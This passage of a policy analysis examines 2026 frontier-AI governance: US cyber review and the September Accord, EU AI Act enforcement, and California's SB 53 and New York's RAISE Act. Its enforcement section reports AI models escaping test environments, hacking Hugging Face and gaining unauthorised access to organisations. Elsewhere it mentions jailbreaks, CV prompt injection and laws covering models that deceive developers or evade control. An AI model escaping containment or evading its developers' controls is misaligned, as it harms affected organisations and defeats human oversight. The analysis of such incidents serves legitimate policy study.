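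Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) went further in an August policy blueprint, writing that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The export-control order and the limited release of GPT-5.6 are clear examples of government influence over access. Two cases are weak evidence for "regularly", but companies that accept a private request to delay a model have little reason to announce it.

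The rules that might have settled the matter remained secret. Officials had until 1 August to produce the voluntary framework, and Hess (2026) wrote on 29 July, in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, that it was nearly finished. The White House announced the framework in August but decided not to publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*), and it was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement "de facto" licensing and asked which models it covered, who had access to the framework and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters because Britain's AISI found a jailbreak in Fable 5 during a short testing period before its launch, and American officials would lose a useful second opinion if the framework ruled out such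 tests.

### The clearinghouse for software flaws

Trump also gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, with help from the NSA and other agencies. Companies can choose whether to join. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate searches for software flaws, check the findings, and help prioritise repairs and distribute patches.

Coordination could address a problem in Project Glasswing, where maintainers received reports much faster than they could patch the flaws. If three companies search the same program, a clearinghouse can combine their findings into one checked report. But somebody still has to write the patch, and the order provides no new money for that work. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

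A central list of unpatched flaws would also be valuable to a hostile government, so the clearinghouse would have to limit who can see each entry and delete sensitive details once they are no longer needed. Ropes & Gray warns that a company's opponents in a lawsuit might later obtain the vulnerability data by subpoena. A 2015 law protects some sharing of security information, but companies would have to check that their reports qualify.

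### Secrecy, favouritism and speed

The case for secret tests is strong. The NSA may know about flaws and attack methods that no public benchmark includes, and a developer can't train a model on test questions it has never seen. Foreign developers could also learn from a published threshold how capable the government thinks a model must be to be dangerous. On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the progressive Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework, but they conceded that officials might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions (Americans for Responsible Innovation et al., 2026).

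These reasons don't justify hiding the procedure. Officials could publish the deadlines, the kinds of risk they consider, the consequences of a designation and how to challenge one without revealing any test questions. If they don't know the procedure, developers can't plan launches and Congress can't judge whether it works.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the narrower criticism that the NSA's director has authority over both the standard and the decision that a model meets it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. The article proposes that research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would probably be good at finding technical errors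 but less well placed to challenge the department's priorities.

Favouritism is a risk both in sharing the framework and in granting early access to the models. The 28 organisations argued that sharing the framework only with the largest AI companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. Early access matters because a security company that gets a new model weeks before its rivals can sell better services. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners. The Federation of American Scientists wants the standards agency NIST to publish criteria based on an applicant's function, which would let a regional power company see whether it qualifies. Published criteria would also make it easier to notice if officials rewarded political allies, although the evidence so far doesn't establish that they have.

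Congress has not passed a law requiring this review, and Trump disclaimed any intention to create a licence. But if officials use the threat of export controls to make companies comply, they get much of the effect of a licence without the hearings, published standards and appeals that normally come with one. A later president could also abolish the scheme in a day, as Trump did with President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

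Supporters can reply that Congress would have taken far too long. The administration had a framework two months after the order was signed, while lawmakers were still introducing major bills in December. Officials can also raise the cyber threshold as ordinary models improve, which fits the idea that strict rules should apply only at the frontier. Both advantages are real, but speed matters most in an emergency, and the review had become routine by the autumn. Outsiders also cannot see the threshold or when it last changed, so it is hard for them to tell whether officials are being flexible or arbitrary.

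The most serious gap is that the tests cover only cyber ability, so a model that could help to create a new pathogen would not qualify as a covered frontier model if it were poor at hacking. One model often has both abilities, as Fable 5 does, and the agencies might notice other dangers while they had access, but the order does not require them to look. The Congressional Research Service sees this focus as part of a shift from AI safety, which includes whether a model's goals match human values, towards security against attacks.

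### The September Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. These commitments concern how a company runs itself, so they can apply to dangers that a test of one model's hacking ability would miss.

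*Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) mentions four layers of controls and audits that could later become law. For now, the Accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

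The administration has since set deadlines. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore hire their auditors before the standards to be audited are settled. They can amend the contracts afterwards, but an auditor who is paid by the company and has no fixed standard is in a poor position to insist on changes.

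A public deadline is still useful, because journalists and investors can easily find out whether a company has hired an auditor. They will find it much harder to judge whether the auditor saw the important evidence. That depends on the scope of each contract, the auditor's right to publish, and whether the audit covers internal deployment, meaning a company's own use of models it may never release.

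### Proposals to put review into law

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) offers a fuller plan. It names no author, but it reads like a political platform and appeals to "decades of national security expertise". Its central idea is a common scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would develop the scale and publish it within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems, a much wider range of hazards than the NSA's tests cover.

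The plan draws on nuclear safety and biology for the principle that protection should increase with danger. The Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets biosafety levels for laboratories. AI is harder to sort than nuclear facilities because a model's abilities may change when someone gives it a better scaffold, whereas inspectors can measure how much radioactive material a building holds. Biosafety is a closer parallel because a laboratory's level depends on the work as well as the organism. An AI scale would similarly have to rate a model together with its tools and likely users.

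Resident federal examiners would check the safeguards while companies build their models. They would have full access to facilities and models, but no say over content moderation or business decisions. The plan compares them to the officials who work inside large banks and nuclear plants to oversee them. With continuous access, examiners could learn about changes made between formal tests, such as a loosened filter, before their release. But examiners who work inside a company for years may become too sympathetic to it. Rotating them and having a separate team run the most important tests would reduce that risk.

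The final part of the plan, on military and intelligence uses, would require documented risk assessments and independent tests for AI tools used in high-risk missions. Contractors would have to disclose known risks and serious incidents, and companies that knowingly hid dangers or recklessly ignored warnings could face civil liability. According to the plan, legal protections for traditional defence contractors can currently shield AI companies even from responsibility for risks they should have anticipated.

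*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three congressional proposals, a draft SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues consider a formal version of the administration's current approach. A law of this kind could give companies a known standard and a body that has to apply it, both of which they lacked in June.

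Some of the industry has moved in the same direction. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), published in December, calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. The company also wants a discussion about banning the most dangerous capabilities. Microsoft may expect fixed rules to suit large companies better than small ones, but the proposal would also bind Microsoft if it builds a frontier model.

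Any mandatory review needs a time limit. *The Frontier Scenario* gives evaluators 30 days and requires them to request any extension in writing, with a reason. If they find nothing in that time, the company can release the model. Such a rule puts pressure on the government to hire enough testers. It could also allow the release of a dangerous model because testing ran late, so the regulator would need a separate emergency power with a high standard of evidence.

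### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government reviews AI systems on the assumption that developers should keep tight control over them. In its dispute with Anthropic, however, the Pentagon objected to the company's control. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a supplier's products out of defence contracts.

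Courts have ruled differently on two designations made under different laws. In August, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other two to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

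The Pentagon's worry has some basis. A developer that hosts a model can change its behaviour without telling the user, as Anthropic did with some of Fable 5's answers, and a commander can't safely plan around a system that might behave differently the next morning. But the military could prevent unannounced changes by running a fixed version on its own servers and approving every update. The worry doesn't apply to a written ban on certain uses, because the customer knows about the ban before signing and can buy from someone else.

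One respectable argument is that elected officials, not a company, should decide how the armed forces use lawful technology. The argument for Anthropic's position is that a supplier may refuse work it considers dangerous, especially where the law has not caught up with what AI can do. Neither argument depends much on frontier capability. A cheaper, older model could sort through millions of private messages, and that surveillance would be just as troubling.

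Whether a vendor's control protects people therefore depends partly on who is using the system. The administration wants Anthropic to closely monitor and stop users who might be criminals or foreign spies, but it regards similar powers as a threat when the user is the Pentagon. On 5 June, three days after signing the order on AI review, Trump issued a memorandum requiring national security agencies to adopt AI systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The Pentagon and Anthropic could both endorse those words and still disagree about who should control the systems.

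## The EU AI Act: duties for the model and for the system

By December 2026, the EU AI Act had been binding law for more than two years, while Congress was still considering bills on frontier AI. The Act covers any company that supplies AI to the EU market, wherever it is based. It has one set of rules for AI models and another for the systems that companies build from them, and many products fall under both.

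### The legal difference between a model and a system

The Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can integrate into many different applications. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 97* explains that a model is an essential part of a system, but becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A company that builds its own model into its own product has to follow the rules for both models and systems.

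Neither text settles whether a filter belongs to the model or to the system. Sun and colleagues wanted clearer definitions partly because laws such as the AI Act give model providers and system providers different duties. The answer matters less for the most capable models, because their providers must reduce the risks that come from people's use of the model, which is hard to do without filters and access controls.

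On this reading, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model in two systems, so Anthropic couldn't meet its duties for that model by assessing only Fable 5. AI agents also usually fall under the rules for both models and systems because, as the European Commission notes, an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has an interface.

### Which models count as a systemic risk

The strictest model rules apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". This risk arises from "high-impact capabilities", can significantly affect the EU market and can spread through the many products that use one model. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold should rise as those models improve.

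The Act also has a numerical test. Under the current text, the European Commission's *Article 51*, officials presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). A common rule of thumb gives an estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens in the training data

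Training a model with 100 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold of 10^25. The European Commission cites an estimate that training at this scale costs tens of millions of euros. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The panel needs a simple majority to issue an alert, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Act lists seven criteria for the decision:

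- the number of weights
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training computation
- the types of input and output
- benchmark results, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which officials presume to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that crossing the training compute threshold is sufficient but not necessary for the strictest rules to apply. A very capable model trained with less compute could therefore still face them.

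Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the resulting duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Most must also write technical documentation and give information to the companies that build on their model, although free and open-source models get some exemptions. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

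### What the Code of Practice adds

These duties fit on about a page, so the Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. It published the Code in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but providers of systemic-risk models who don't sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" (the Act, as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*).

The Code's Safety and Security chapter, written for providers of models with systemic risk, contains ten commitments. A signatory first writes a framework describing how it will manage risk. For each model, it then identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. It must always consider loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a risk isn't acceptable, the signatory has to reduce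 it or keep the model off the market.

Most of the measures that reduce risk are outside the model's weights. The chapter's examples include filtering inputs and outputs, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, and limiting API access to vetted users, as it did with Mythos Preview. A company can also widen access gradually as it learns how people use the model. It does not have to adopt all of these measures, but those it chooses must withstand attacks such as jailbreaks.

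Signatories must also protect the weights of unreleased and hosted models from theft. They have to specify which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard leaves out sophisticated insiders, so a company can't assume that following its own policy will satisfy the Code.

Tests have to reflect how people will really use the model, including any scaffold they are likely to add. Outside evaluators must take part unless the company can show that the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could weaken the requirement, because few organisations can test a frontier model well. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators in September 2026. Constantin (2026) observed in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Europe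 had written much of what Amodei wanted into law a year earlier.

After release, a signatory keeps monitoring the model and gives some independent researchers free access to study it. It also sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model and updates the report when something material changes, such as new tools or a large increase in the computing power the model uses to answer. The update requirement is a direct response to configuration drift. The company largely judges, at least initially, whether a loosened filter counts as material.

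A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure after learning that its model was involved, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The remaining commitments cover record-keeping and who inside the company is responsible for risk.

The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list. The Act binds all these developers if they supply models to the EU, but the Commission has to assess each non-signatory's own method of compliance.

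### A hiring assistant, from the model to the hospital

Suppose a software vendor connects to a frontier model through an API. The vendor writes a system prompt, adds a database of vacancies and an interface, and sells the result to a hospital, which uses it to rank nurses' job applications. The model's developer is the model provider, the vendor is the system provider, and the hospital is what the Act calls a "deployer".

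The Act classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. The classification depends on the assistant's purpose, so it would still apply if the vendor switched to a small, old model. The three organisations would have the following duties.

| Subject | Model provider | Vendor | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests the model for systemic risks, such as help with weapons | Tests the assistant for accuracy and bias, and completes a conformity assessment before selling it | Checks that the data it enters suit the assistant's purpose |
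| Information | Tells the vendor what the model can and can't do | Gives the hospital instructions for use | Tells applicants and staff that it uses the assistant |
| Human oversight | No specific duty for hiring | Designs the assistant so that people can understand and override it | Assigns trained staff to oversee it |
| Security | Protects the weights and servers | Makes the assistant resist tampering, such as hidden instructions in a CV | Follows the vendor's instructions |
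| Records and incidents | Reports serious incidents to the AI Office | Monitors the assistant after sale and reports serious incidents to a national authority | Keeps logs for at least six months and reports serious incidents to the vendor and the authorities |

Only the first column applies in full today. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amended the Act, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems such as this one to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, the date is 2 August 2028. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that the Commission had wanted to tie these dates to the availability of technical standards, but lawmakers preferred fixed ones. The delay gives companies certainty, but job applicants have to wait longer for protection from biased ranking,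 an ordinary harm, while the rules for frontier dangers are already in force.

The Omnibus delayed other duties less. Since August, providers have had to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and the makers of systems already on the market were given only until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. The Omnibus also banned "nudification" systems and left the 10^25 presumption in place.

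### When someone changes the assistant

If the vendor fine-tunes the model on past job applications, the Commission's guidelines treat it as a model provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) examines this test. If the original took 10^26 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25. By the rule of thumb above, fine-tuning a model with a trillion weights on 50 million tokens takes about 3 × 10^20 operations, roughly 100,000 times less. For a systemic-risk model, a vendor that doesn't know the original figure can use a third of 10^25 instead, and this fine-tuning would still fall far below that threshold.

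The test spares nearly every vendor from duties that only a large developer could carry out. However, computation is a bad measure of how much a modification changes the danger. Someone can train away a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the computation that would make them a model provider. If the developer hosts the model, it can still refuse the training data or keep its filters on the fine-tuned model.

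The hospital could take on the vendor's role much more easily. activeMind.legal's *Article 25* reproduces the rule that a user becomes the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on it or substantially modifying it. Changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk has the same effect. If a recruiter at the hospital set up an ordinary office chatbot to rank the applicants, the hospital might become responsible for a conformity assessment, probably without anyone realising it.

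A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. A vendor that expects to retrain its assistant every quarter can therefore assess those updates in advance. It's harder to plan for changes the model provider makes behind the API. A new model version could rank nurses differently even if the vendor hadn't changed its own code. Modulos, a compliance software company, argues that swapping the model leaves the hospital's duties unchanged if the purpose stays the same. That seems right for the hospital, but the vendor would still have to check whether its old test results held. The vendor's contract with the model provider should include a fixed model version and notice of any change. According to CERRE, the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification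 as of June.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The European Commission says providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

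The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. The office expected companies to have their documentation ready and to have signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions.

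The first serious dispute concerns events before the enforcement powers began. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests cover outside evaluation, the monitoring of use, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape.

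Lawyers doubt that the Act reaches this far. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The Commission can reply that, under Recital 97, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, and that the duty to reduce systemic risks, which RGPD's *Article 55* reproduces, covers risks from a model's development as well as its use. The exemption would be a weak defence for a company that tested a model already on sale, but the companies have the better reading of the definition for models they have not yet released.

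A Commission spokesperson told reporters on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission has been more cautious in practice. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January, but the Commission said publicly that it had only asked for information and was assessing the replies.

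The US export-control order took Fable 5 offline within hours, while the EU had not opened a formal case more than four months after the first incident became public. But a company facing an EU fine gets protections that Anthropic lacked in June. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes rules on access to the file and written replies to preliminary findings. The Commission could probably move faster without giving up these protections if it had more staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that its evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began.

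The EU also needs to learn of incidents sooner. Gao writes that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out about the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of fundamental rights law. It doesn't list hacking, so a company could argue that an intrusion that caused little lasting damage fell outside it.

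### Mythos in Europe

The Act's duties begin when a provider places a model on the EU market, which means first supplying it there for distribution or use in the course of commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Anthropic's release of the Mythos models was limited, but the Act doesn't require a public launch, so giving Mythos 5 to a single European power company would probably be enough. If Anthropic had supplied it only to American companies, the EU would have had much less authority over a model that could find flaws in European software.

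European officials first had to rely on Anthropic's goodwill for access. The company offered its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but ENISA got Mythos 5 only in September, three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in June that access would become mandatory where necessary once the AI Office had its full powers. That power lets officials evaluate a model for compliance, but it doesn't entitle European hospitals or software companies to use the model for their own defence.

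The Commission's known requests to Anthropic concern the testing incidents, not the decision to release Mythos only to a selected group. On 7 July, the Commission announced its main response to the wider cyber threat, an action plan that relies on other EU laws and networks for detecting and responding to attacks (European Commission, 2026).

### Three objections and the Commission's replies

Training computation is an imperfect sign of danger, and the Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations doesn't rise automatically as models advance. An old model can therefore stay above the threshold after better ones have overtaken it, while a more efficient new model falls below it. The European Commission replies that the AI Office continuously monitors the technology, and that the list of systemic-risk models may change as society adapts. The Commission can amend the threshold and designate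 individual models below it. These powers are a good remedy if officials use them promptly, but officials must notice a smaller model before they can designate it. Raising the threshold would also lift the systemic-risk duties from every model below the new level at once, including any that were still dangerous.

Other critics worry that the firm responsible for fixing a problem may be unable to investigate it. If the hiring assistant ranks older nurses unfairly, the vendor must fix it but can't inspect the training data or the weights. The model provider could investigate, but its strictest duties concern systemic risks, and unfair ranking in one product may not count as one. The Act partly addresses this by requiring the two to agree in writing on the information and technical help that the vendor needs, but a small vendor has little bargaining power against a frontier developer. The AI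 Office has opened a complaint channel for companies in this position and is writing guidelines on how to divide responsibilities.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* defends the light treatment of most companies that adapt models, arguing that the vast majority can build on existing models without an excessive burden. It also concedes that the Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National supervision is patchy. By March, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would act as their single point of contact, so a vendor's customers in some countries may have trouble finding out where to complain.

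The Code's vagueness is harder to defend. Signatories set their own levels of acceptable risk, and the Code gives no figures for how long a filter should withstand expert attack or how many harmless requests it may block. Fixed figures would suit some systems badly, since Fable 5 relies on filters, while Mythos Preview's main safeguard was restricting who could use it. But without them, the Commission may struggle to prove that a company did too little. It could publish worked examples of adequate and inadequate safeguards for each kind of system, which would leave companies free to choose their methods.

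So far the Commission has given detailed guidance on how companies should organise themselves. Its study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets the commitment on internal responsibilities. Someone must oversee systemic risk, someone must own it, others must support and monitor the work, and others must provide assurance that it is done properly. The study includes a detailed checklist and recommends enough money, staff and computing power for these jobs. Companies can act on this advice now, but questions such as how strong a biology filter must be will probably stay open until the Commission decides a case.

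## California's SB 53: regulating the company as well as the product

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large AI developers to publish safety rules for the whole company and follow them. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers don't need permission to release a model, and the Act doesn't let state officials take one off the market, a power the European Commission has.

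State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have created a legal duty to take reasonable care against mass casualties and other very costly harms, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom signed SB 53 a year later. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presents the law as a way to build public trust while the industry keeps innovating.

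### Who has to comply

The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines two tiers of developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

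Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, and may not punish whistleblowers. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. The Act's civil penalty clause also covers only large developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no penalty under that clause.

Revenue is a questionable test for deciding which developers face the stricter duties. A laboratory could raise $5 billion from investors and train a model above the computation threshold, yet avoid those duties because it sells nothing.

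SB 53's computation threshold also leaves out models that used less computation but would probably perform as well as those above it. An early version of SB 1047 covered such models, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. From 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, but they will take effect only if the legislature adopts them. The Center for Data Innovation contrasts this with the EU, where the Commission can amend the threshold on its own, and worries that legal definitions of "frontier" will diverge.

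### What counts as a catastrophe

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
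- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The condition about human oversight excludes a lot from the definition. Human operators approved the main stages of the 2025 espionage campaign, so a similar attack might not qualify even if it caused billions of dollars in damage.

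The definition also excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't use this exclusion to dismiss a danger because a competitor's chatbot already gives the same answers. California's rule is stricter here than Google DeepMind's framework and Anthropic's jailbreak scale, which both allow discounting a danger for that reason.

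### Rules that the company writes for itself

A large developer's framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, which mitigations it applies, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages risks from its own use of its models. The company must review the framework every year and publish any materially changed version within 30 days, with a justification. It may weaken its commitments, provided it discloses the change this way. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its scaling policy is the kind of change that the rule requires companies to disclose.

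The framework is binding because a large developer that breaks its own rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same maximum applies to false statements, missing documents and unreported incidents. Only the attorney general can sue. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $300 million. Bad publicity will probably deter such a company more than the penalty.

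Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

### Are the filters covered?

As reproduced by CounselStack, SB 53 defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a machine-based system with varying autonomy that infers from its input how to generate outputs. This is nearly the same as the EU's definition of an AI system. Read literally, it could cover the filters and scaffold around a neural network as well as the weights.

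Other parts of the Act suggest that a filter isn't part of the model, and this is the better reading. The Act identifies a frontier model by the computation used to train it, which fits a neural network much better than a product. It also describes a model being combined with "other software", and attempting to subvert its developer's "controls or monitoring", as if the software and controls were separate from the model.

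Filters still matter under the Act because they are mitigations. If a company promises a biology filter of a certain strength in its framework, removing the filter could violate the framework. But the Act sets no minimum strength, and a vague promise would be very hard to enforce.

The definition matters when a company loosens a filter, because a "substantially modified" model requires a new public report. Each large developer describes in its framework how it decides what is substantial, so one company could treat a much weaker filter as a substantial modification while another counts only changes to the weights. Anthropic could also treat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as one model, although the public report would be far more useful if it covered both products.

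### Incidents and whistleblowers

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as theft of model weights or loss of control of a model if either causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

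If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would therefore have to report it under this rule only if someone got hurt. This is a serious omission, because the state could do most to limit the damage before the thief uses them. Similarly, if nobody was hurt in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and the damage stayed below $1 billion, OpenAI would have had to report it only if its models had deceived the company in the way the Act describes.

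The whistleblower rules are stronger, but they protect a small group. They cover employees whose job involves dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents and who report concerns about catastrophic danger or violations of the Act to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Other employees rely on California's general whistleblower law.

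### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was much tougher when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. It required a yearly outside audit and banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how the amended version of 27 March 2026 dropped the audit and the ban and copied California's main definitions and thresholds. Several differences between the two states' laws remain.

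| Subject | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Whistleblowers | Special protection | No special protection |
| Registration | None | Large developers file ownership details at least every two years and pay a fee |
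| Regulator's power to add duties | No comparable power | Broad, including new reporting requirements |

The last row may matter most in the long run, because a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can adapt the rules as the technology changes, while California's officials mostly have to wait for the legislature to change them.

### The first year and the threat from Washington

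Published documents such as OpenAI's May explanation and Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework show some of what companies did to comply in 2026. The public can see less of the state's side because incident reports are exempt from public records requests and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to produce its first anonymised summary until 2027. Published frameworks can't show whether companies reported every incident they should have.

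The federal government wants to override state AI laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing agencies to challenge state laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to pre-empt state laws, that is, to replace or block them with a federal one. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and Cooley advised companies that both state acts would remain in force until Congress or the courts intervened.

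SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer. The second exception could let the Pentagon, for instance, override part of the Act through the terms of a purchase contract.

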